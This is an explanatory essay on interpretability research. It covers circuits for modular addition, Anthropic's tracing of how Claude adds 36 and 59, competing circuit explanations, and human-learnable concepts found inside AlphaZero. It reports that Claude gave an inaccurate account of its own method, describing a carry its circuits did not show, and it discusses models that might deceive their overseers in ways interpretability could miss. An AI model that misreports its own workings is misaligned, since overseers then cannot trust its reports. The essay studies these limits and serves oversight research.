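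*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks at a higher level as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which several remainders can identify a number. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only one number is a strong candidate on every circle. In the example of 80 + 60, the candidates from the circle with k = 14 include the answer, 27, but also 19 and 35, which are each eight places away.

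Researchers agree on part of the explanation. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. In another network that adds, *Assign and Add* (2026) found that the input to each neuron was almost exactly one wave for the first number plus one for the second, the same form that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assume. Researchers still disagree about how a network gets from two separate positions to their sum. This central step was in dispute more than two years after the first explanation, even though these networks are tiny and every number in them is available.

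### Replacing a language model with a more readable copy

A language model does far more than add, and superposition makes its neurons hard to interpret individually. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing what happens inside a model as it answers a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024.

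The method builds on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a set of activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large stock. They reveal which features are present but not how the model computes one from another. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, a transcoder instead imitates the neurons of a layer. It receives the same input as they do and has to produce the same output, but with features that are mostly inactive at any moment. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

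ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)a(1) + W(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

Here a(1) is the list of feature activations at layer 1, W(1→ℓ) contains the weights from those features to layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the transcoder's estimate of the original neurons' output in layer ℓ. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the real output, and penalises active features so that only a few are active at a time. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

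Putting the transcoder in place of all the neurons gives a replacement model. It is a rough copy. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts. (The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was very confident, so the test was fairly hard.)

For a single prompt they therefore make a more exact copy, the local replacement model. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real output and the transcoder's. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from, at their original values. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original, but because it is built to do so, the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

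The researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight between them. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 to some target contributes 1, and a second feature with activation 3 and a weight of −0.2 contributes −0.6, so the target receives a total of 0.4 from the two. The contributions can be added this way only because the researchers have fixed everything else that could make the relationship nonlinear.

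A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Automatic pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the explanation, but tens of thousands of arrows remain. People then read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label it, and combine features that seem to play the same role. The finished diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by changing features in that model. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features in the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

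### How Claude adds 36 and 59

For the sum 36 + 59, the attribution graph contains several parallel paths. One path deals with the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The researchers call the combination feature a lookup table feature, because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Another path deals with rough size. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path has intermediate precision. Together, the paths favour a number that is near 92 and ends in 5, and the model answers 95.

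Ameisen and colleagues show why the lookup step is needed. Each feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature received one contribution from each number and had to detect every sum equal to 5. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both have to pass the threshold. But the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 together use the same four contributions, so at least one of them would pass too, even though those sums are 4 and 6. The model can avoid this by first detecting particular combinations and then grouping those that give the same result.

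Addition is a good test of the method because the researchers could run all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature is active. On a grid of the first number against the second, a feature for a particular sum appears as a diagonal stripe, and a last-digit feature appears as a regular pattern of dots.

The researchers also set the features for a number ending in 6 to the negative of their original values. The model then output 98 with high confidence instead of 95. This answer was about the right size but had the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give the last digit of 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but the model output 91. They warn against reading too much into such numbers. The experiment supports the claim that the model processes size and last digit separately, but it does not show that we can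 predict the model's errors exactly.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of volume 36, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Someone reading only the model's output would have little reason to suspect that it uses the same feature for a citation and a sum.

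Studies of other models give broadly similar accounts. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier work by Nikankin and others, who found a "bag of heuristics" in which different neurons respond to a range of values, a remainder or a pattern of digits. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces addition in the open model Llama-3.1-8B partly to 28 neurons in one layer, which use waves much as the modular addition network does. The model adds in base 10 even when the question is about something cyclic, where adding on a circle would seem more natural.

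But not all models add the same way. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models that learned addition from scratch developed waves when they had to produce the answer in several tokens. When the answer fit in one token, the strategy they learned could vary with the procedure that adjusted their weights. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) found that, in a small Llama model trained on sums, probes could read the last digit of each number being added but hardly any trace of the last digit of the sum. Giving the model a better internal representation of numbers did not enable it to add longer numbers than it had trained on.

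### The carry that the model reported

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had arrived at 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers had found a different method inside the model. They traced the answer again with the new wording of the prompt and found the same features as before.

They think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right, whatever the method. Its explanations imitate the ones in its training text, where people described how they did their own sums. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) adds that a model explains an answer through a new computation, which starts from the answer already given and need not use the process that produced it.

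The form of an explanation may also be part of the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a transformer does many things at once, while a verbal account must go step by step, so the account tends to leave things out however large the model is. A faithful answer from Claude would have been something like "I estimated the size while looking up the last digit", but few people have ever described adding two-digit numbers that way in writing.

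The model's answer was partly right, since it did in effect look up 6 + 9. The evidence against a carry is weaker than the evidence for the two paths. The researchers could confirm the paths by changing them, but a carry could be missing from their graph because the graph captures only part of the computation. Other models may do something closer to the school method. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that Baeumel and others found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. It also describes Wen and others' model of errors in ten-digit sums, in which noise pushes a hidden carry signal over the boundary between digits.

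Even so, the case is a real example of how the perfect scanner's user might sincerely report a carry that never happened. The researchers noticed the mismatch only because they had worked out the method without relying on the model's report. A similar result from the scanner would be especially instructive, because its user would learn both how they add and that they were wrong about it.

It also suggests that researchers lose less than they might fear by being unable to experience a network from the inside. But the comparison with people is limited, because Claude learned its explanation from people's descriptions, whereas a person who reports carrying a digit may at least be remembering something.

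Reading more of a model's explanations would not reliably reveal such mismatches. *What Would Falsify It?* points out that if an explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer, the computation that produced the explanation may have ignored that influence or used it without mentioning it, and the text would be the same either way. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) therefore compares circuits with written reasoning. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tries to make the explanations more accurate, and other researchers have directly tested whether models can report their internal states.

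### How much the method misses

The sum is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these. Even in those cases, they describe only a small fraction of what the model does.

Much of the rest is in the error terms, which have no explanation. For Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%. On the smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the influence on the output they could trace through features back to the prompt rather than to an error term, and the score was 0.61 out of 1. A more lenient measure, which gives partial credit when most of the important inputs to a node are features, was 0.80. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.617 and 0.902 for an improved transcoder, but on a different model, so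 the numbers are not directly comparable.

An average can hide complete failures on individual prompts. In one case, a user asked for malware using scrambled spelling, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal. In another, Claude correctly chose 1945, option B, from three possible years for the end of the Second World War. The graph shows that it answered B because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model identified B as correct. That step depends on attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

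The transcoder may also produce the right output through different steps from the model's. On a prompt about capital cities, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. This shorter account is easier to read, but it is wrong if the original model passes the information along step by step. When the researchers changed a feature in both the original and the copy, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed more with each layer after that.

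Labels are another source of error. When they looked only at ordinary text, the researchers thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5. They could correct this because they had the results for all 10,000 sums. Nobody can list every request a model might refuse, so similar mistakes in labeling refusal features would be much harder to catch.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced person doing this analysis can often see the key mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, but tests take longer. Anthropic's summary of the research gives a figure of a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words, while the written reasoning of modern models runs to thousands. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) aims to reduce the work of grouping and labelling features. Other groups have rebuilt the method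 for openly available models, as Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe, so outsiders can now check such results themselves.

On safety, Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the method may sometimes reveal reasoning that a model's answers do not. But they consider a failure to find problems only modest evidence that there are none, because the method could easily have missed the part that mattered.

### When several explanations fit one network

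More than one explanation of a network may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation of some very small networks. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. You can build this from simpler steps in several ways. For example, you could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or you could check whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first.

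The researchers first searched for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps consistent with their activity. They found 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where changing a value had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

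The simplicity of the task may partly explain this ambiguity. Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, which leaves very little evidence to separate one reading from another, and the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained a network on up to four logical tasks at once. But larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The ambiguity also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

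The network also may not rely on a circuit that works on its own. A building can have three staircases, each sufficient to get everyone out, while most people use the same one. Some of the 85 circuits may be spare routes like this, in which case they would not be competing explanations. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because the researchers found them by changing values inside the complete network.

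Two papers from 2026 find the problem in language models too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports circuits with different structures but the same function in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. Thirty connections have more than a billion possible subsets, and many of these produce nearly the same scores. Small differences in the scores don't change the model's answer if the right answer is ahead by a clear margin.

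*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that the circuits are different versions of one underlying mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own circuits could not stand in for one another, and that reasonable choices in the analysis changed the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which covered three families of language models, found that two common ways of disabling neurons, setting them to zero and giving them values from another input, gave completely different results for the same neurons. It also found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

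These studies concern circuits made of neurons and other built-in components. Nobody knows yet whether circuits made of features, like the one for 36 + 59, have as many alternatives. But when researchers reversed Claude's features for 6, it answered 98, which rules out many rival accounts because few of them would predict that number.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether having a single explanation matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. An explanation of a network may likewise be good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. Whether this is enough depends on what they want to know. Two accounts of how Claude adds could be equally useful for changing the last digit of its answer. But if only one of them included carrying the 1, at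 most one could correctly show whether Claude's own explanation of its method was true.

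## Chess concepts that no person had

The networks that add numbers use unusual methods, but researchers could explain them with existing mathematics. Other networks may be harder to explain because they may have learned concepts that are new to everyone. If you watched your own brain through a perfect scanner, most of the thoughts on the screen would involve concepts you have. A researcher with a complete record of such a network's activations would be more like the koan's observer, who watches a hash table without ever having heard of one.

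Chess is a good subject for investigating this because the best programs play far better than any person, and people have written about the game for centuries, so researchers can compare what a program has learned with a large body of human knowledge. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, so it cannot have copied its concepts from people.

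### Human concepts without human games

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and computes a probability for each move, along with the expected result of the game. The search uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network.

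The researchers wrote each concept as a rule that assigns a number to any position. One rule gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others score king safety or how freely the pieces can move. Many of the rules came from Stockfish 8, a strong chess program whose programmers had built in human knowledge of the game. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict each number from the activations at each layer of AlphaZero, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They did this for versions of AlphaZero from many stages of its training.

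The probes could detect many of the concepts, at least in part. They usually did badly on versions of AlphaZero from before about 32,000 training steps and much better on later ones. Accuracy typically rose over the first ten of the network's 20 main layers and then levelled off. The researchers also estimated how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. By 128,000 steps, these values were close to the ones beginners learn.

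Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, reached similar conclusions from the games alone, before seeing the other results. The version from 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the version from 16,000, which he attributed to the earlier version's crude evaluation of the pieces. After that, the main improvement he noticed was in evaluating king safety. So a person could explain much of AlphaZero's early progress in ordinary chess terms.

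But some human concepts fitted AlphaZero less well as it grew stronger. Probes for Stockfish's threat score became more accurate during training and then less accurate. In 12 positions, a probe for Stockfish's overall score rated White's chances far higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Both programs have something like a concept of who is winning, but the concepts differ. McGrath and colleagues suggest that Stockfish's scoring rule can ignore unfinished exchanges because its search plays them out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to look ahead a little.

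The later layers were also harder to explain. McGrath and colleagues split the activations into recurring patterns with non-negative matrix factorisation, which Jonas and Kording had used on the game chip, and most of the patterns in later layers remain unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a sharper change in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes trained for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, were 70 to 85% accurate in the early layers and 50 to 65% accurate by layer 15. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

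The drop in accuracy is weak evidence for alien concepts. Late layers have to produce a move, and a network that has already used the fact that a knight is well placed may no longer need to store it. The network may also still store it in a form that a simple probe cannot read. A more powerful probe might find it, but such a probe might also construct a concept that the network doesn't have. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, imagines a mind-reader who knows German examining the brain of someone who doesn't. By combining the person's reactions to particular letters, the mind-reader could find a pattern that occurs whenever the person sees a German verb, even though only the mind-reader knows German. Simple probes reduce this risk, but they can find only concepts that a researcher has already thought of.

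### Finding a concept before naming it

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that people did not have and teach them to some of the world's best players. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions' Elo ratings differed by 75 points, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. Concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training were more likely to matter in these positions than concepts that both versions shared.

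For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it chooses and worse lines that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that the chosen line contains more of some concept, and that the concept is a direction in activation space. They looked for a vector v that satisfies

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same step of a rejected line. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Many vectors can meet this condition, so they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This tends to set most entries to zero. (The inequality also needs a small margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it.)

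Suppose there are only two activations. The chosen line gives (3, 2) and then (4, 1), and the rejected line gives (1, 1) and then (2, 2). The first activation is 2 higher in the chosen line both times, while the second is higher once and lower once. With a margin of 1, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0), which ignores the second activation. Schut and colleagues used one layer with 16,384 activations, so many vectors could fit a single pair of lines by chance. To narrow the choice, they added rejected lines that branched off later in the plan.

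The researchers could find a concept this way without first naming it. Once they had a vector, they could search for other positions in which it satisfied the same inequalities. These positions served as examples of the concept, and the researchers later turned some into puzzles.

### What the filters kept and discarded

A vector found this way might represent nothing useful, so Schut and colleagues tested whether its examples could teach another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the examples. The researchers trained the student to imitate the finished program on some examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

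Students learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions. For the concepts shown in the article, 50 passes through a small set of examples taught a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But students trained on the examples also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. The examples may therefore have taught chess in general as well as one concept.

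This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. It was probably right to remove many of them, because they fitted only one position or described something that even weak versions of AlphaZero could already do. But the filter would also remove a real concept that takes thousands of examples to learn, or one that makes sense only after several others. Such concepts matter most for deciding whether people can understand networks, and the study cannot show how many there were. People might also be unable to learn a concept that passed the test, because the student had the same design as its teacher and had learned chess in the same way.

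The researchers then checked whether the remaining concepts were new. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and worked out the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. If u₁ʰ, u₂ʰ and so on are the directions from human games, and u₁ᵃ, u₂ᵃ and so on those from AlphaZero's games, the novelty score of a concept is

min ‖v − Σβᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σγᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

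Each half is the error that remains after rebuilding v as closely as possible from the first k directions of one set. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild the concept more accurately than those from human games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 original vectors passed both filters.

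In the layer with 16,384 activations, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games, which was already some sign that AlphaZero's games contained something extra. But the test for whether a concept is new only compares the positions that people and AlphaZero reach, both described by AlphaZero's activations. It does not examine what people know, so an idea that a grandmaster fully understands but seldom gets to use might still pass as new.

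### Four grandmasters and their scores

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions, counting women's and blitz titles, according to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

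| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The article gives the last score as 7 of 15, but its percentages fit 7 of 16. Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 (46%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

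In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it attacked a knight and invited Black to chase it away with a pawn, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour's only apparent effect is to move Black's pawn, but that makes a later sacrifice work. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a bad trade by the usual values, and calmly continues developing. White is better because the pawn's move has exposed Black's king, and would be losing if the pawn had stayed at home. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

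Schut and colleagues had trouble saying what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They described it roughly as using an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces, but said this may miss a lot. Their graph of how it relates to known concepts linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The grandmasters called ideas in the puzzles "something new" and "not natural". If they did learn the concept, they could use it even though neither they nor the researchers could define it, much as the neurofeedback participants learned to produce a brain pattern without knowing what it meant.

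The scores are weak evidence that this happened. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error must be too small, because the gains are whole numbers and no set of whole numbers that fits the other results has a standard error below about 0.32. With the larger error, the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which would still be unusual by chance. A cruder test is less favourable: if each of the ten scores that changed was as likely to rise as to fall, eight or more would rise about 5% of the time.

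The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by luck, or the grandmasters may have warmed up. They may also have noticed that the obvious move was usually wrong and started looking for strange ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility but argue that players at this level look for strange moves anyway. A better test would give some grandmasters puzzles from the right concept and others equally surprising puzzles from AlphaZero's games with no concept in common. Only the first group's extra improvement would count as learning the concept.

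Such a comparison would also show what looking inside AlphaZero contributed. The grandmasters studied moves that the researchers had chosen with the help of activations, but never saw the activations themselves. People have learned from superhuman programs without that help. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, surprised experts with its 37th move in a game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a study by Shin and colleagues which found that human players have since improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. The internal vectors may have made the grandmasters' lessons more efficient, as they did for the student programs, but nobody has tested this on people.

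### Whether different networks learn the same concepts

How often researchers will meet unfamiliar concepts depends partly on whether the structure of the world makes some concepts more useful than others. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that it does, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. For example, to predict how hard the gas in a balloon pushes on the rubber, you need little more than the temperature, volume and amount of gas, not the position of every molecule. A person or machine that has to make such predictions should therefore arrive at something like temperature. If most useful concepts are like this, a capable network should share many of ours.

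AlphaZero developed concepts such as the value of a queen without any human examples, presumably because these concepts help to win games. But its choice of first move developed differently from people's. Early recorded games nearly all began with the same move, and players broadened their choice over the centuries. AlphaZero started by treating all 20 possible first moves alike, then narrowed its choice until the spread was equivalent to about seven equally likely moves.

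Separate training runs also differed. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, one run gave a particular reply a probability of 93% and another gave it 5.5%, favoring a reply that experts consider equally good. This is compatible with natural abstraction, since the game gives little reason to prefer either reply. But someone who has learned one network's habits cannot assume that the next network will share them.

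The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes a related claim about networks in general. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it, increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if their designs differ or one learns from pictures and another from text. To test this, researchers can give 1,000 photographs to an image model and their captions to a language model, then find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model's activation space. If the models were unrelated, the two lists would share only about 0.1 items on average. A much larger overlap means that the models group things similarly.

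Early results showed more agreement between more capable models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. To correct for this, the researchers compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling the pairs, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

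Two models can agree on each item's nearest neighbour but disagree on the distances between items. Suppose one model places three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 100. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the third is much farther from the others in the second model. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so it is unclear how to interpret the contrast between them.

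Even if all networks had the same concepts, those concepts would not necessarily be human. Most of these models learned from pictures and text that people made, which could explain some of the resemblance to human concepts. If very capable networks converge because they all describe the world more accurately than people do, they may converge on concepts that people have not discovered. For example, every strong chess program might have the same concept of when to provoke a pawn, one that grandmasters don't have.

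Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between people and machines to widen, because superhuman systems will know things that people don't. They accept that the gap seemed to narrow while models were catching up with people. They also point out that meaningless changes to a prompt can drastically alter a model's answer, and that nobody has learned to reason about these effects. This is weaker evidence of unfamiliar concepts, because the model's reaction may simply be a fault.

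### Unnamed, hard to learn, or out of reach

When Steven Byrnes distinguished useful clues from full understanding, he gave the physicist Edward Witten's ideas about string theory as an example of concepts that he would never really understand. TsviBT, who wrote the koan about the hash table, similarly predicts that researchers trying to interpret a mind would have some easy successes and then get stuck. To go further, they would have to reflect on their own thinking, find new ways of understanding it, and look for something similar in the mind they were studying. This process would "completely grind to a halt" once that mind came up with concepts new to humanity. TsviBT does not count current language models as minds, so successes so far in interpreting them do not refute the prediction.

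A concept may be unfamiliar only because it lacks a name. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and cosiness, often in company. English has no single word for it, but English speakers can understand it from a sentence or two. If a network's concepts are like this, labelling them takes some work, but people need little study to understand them.

A concept may also be hard to learn, requiring years of training or many examples. Witten's ideas, which Byrnes uses as an example, are hard in this way. Most people can't follow them, but other physicists can. AlphaZero's concepts seem to be both unnamed and hard to learn, since world champions got fewer than half of the puzzles right even after studying the solutions.

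Finally, a concept might be beyond any person, however much time and teaching they had. An experiment could hardly prove this, because a failed lesson may only mean that the teaching was bad, but a single person learning the concept would disprove it. TsviBT's prediction is strongest for concepts beyond any person and weaker for the rest. Schut and colleagues started from differences between good and bad plans inside AlphaZero, rather than from human thinking, and let people learn from the results. This may be the kind of "other approach" that TsviBT says researchers would need, although chess makes it easier because people's answers can be checked against AlphaZero's.

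### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for the concepts that people and machines do not share, partly to stop researchers from reading too much into familiar labels. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. The label suggests that the neuron responds to what people mean by sentiment. A new word, such as "sentiment" with a small M for machine, would remind researchers that what the neuron tracks may differ from the human concept in ways nobody has worked out.

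A word also has to be useful. "The exact arrangement of the chairs around my table" describes something real, but nobody needs a word for it, and a word like "thing" covers too much to be informative. Hewitt and colleagues think a complete description of a network's circuits would similarly be too detailed, and a summary of its behaviour too vague. They add that a new word is only worth teaching if the learner is nearly ready for the concept, which is why Schut and colleagues chose world champions.

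Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) put the idea into practice in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and give it the vector of an unrelated word. They then train only that vector, until a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, produces the kind of answer found in a set of examples.

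They tested seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers, on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They measured how much of the gap each word closed between the model's usual answers and the examples:

(new score − usual score) / (example score − usual score)

On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap. The researchers also asked the model to define each word, then tested the definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. The definitions closed 83% of the gap on average, but they varied a lot. One word, which made the model use "like" far too often, closed 103% of the gap, slightly overshooting the examples. The model's definition of that word closed only 32%, so the model had learned to follow the word better than it could explain it.

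Gemma offered "lack" as one of the synonyms for a word that meant "answer in one sentence". This seemed wrong to the researchers, but when they asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the examples. The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes them as consistent for the model but nearly meaningless to people.

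The experiments mostly taught a model words for concepts that people already had, such as flattery. Understanding an unfamiliar network requires the harder task of teaching a person the network's own concepts. Hewitt and colleagues took a step towards this by training a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would consider more probable. They could use the word to request such answers, but that doesn't explain what makes them more probable. "Lack" has the same limitation, since nobody knows why it has the effect it does. Naming a concept makes it easier to discuss and test, but doesn't necessarily make it easy to understand.

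Teaching could help with that, and a language model could do some of the teaching. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes long conversations in which a model keeps track of what a person understands and adapts its explanations. The grandmasters had no such help. They could not try a different move and see AlphaZero's reply, though Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this as an improvement. But agentic interpretability depends on the model's cooperation, and the paper describes it as less suitable for high-stakes cases in which a model might be deceptive. A person who does not yet understand a subject would also struggle to notice if the model left something out.

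### Human-readability as a conjecture

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a machine's concept alien if it affects what the machine does and no translation or explanation could make it comprehensible to people. Most interpretability research assumes that such concepts matter little, and the paper states this assumption explicitly as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within a certain class, while the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people as much time as they need, along with good explanations, memory aids and other tools.

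Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability needs the principle, because researchers cannot explain a network whose concepts are mostly incomprehensible. They say they offer no arguments that the principle is true. They think researchers should consider changing direction if somebody disproved even the weak form. This seems right for anyone who wants a complete explanation, but too strong for anyone who would settle for the useful clues Byrnes described. The weak form may also not be enough to detect deception, which, as Wiblin pointed out, could be in the part of the network that nobody understands.

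The AlphaZero study is compatible with both forms and cannot confirm either. Four exceptional players may have learned eight concepts, but the researchers had picked those concepts from the small fraction that another program could learn quickly. To estimate how much of AlphaZero people can understand, researchers would have to sample its concepts without first removing the difficult ones.

The conjecture is not yet precise enough to prove or refute, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open how to define the class of intelligences it covers and how to measure "most" of a system's behaviour. They hope for something like the theory of computation, in which any universal computer can imitate any other. But imitation is easier than understanding, since someone could simulate a pocket calculator electron by electron without understanding how it works.

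## Language models that report on their own activations

The user of the perfect scanner both does the thinking and watches it. Unlike a chess program, a language model can answer questions about its own activations. It is hard to know when to believe the answers, since a description can be convincing and still wrong, like Claude's account of carrying the 1. To check such a report, researchers need another way of knowing what the activations contained.

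### Adding a known thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by adding a known pattern to a model's activations and then asking the model whether it noticed anything. Lindsey calls this concept injection. (The study first appeared in 2025.)

To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey asked Claude to talk about bread, recorded the activations at one layer just before it answered, and subtracted the average for other words:

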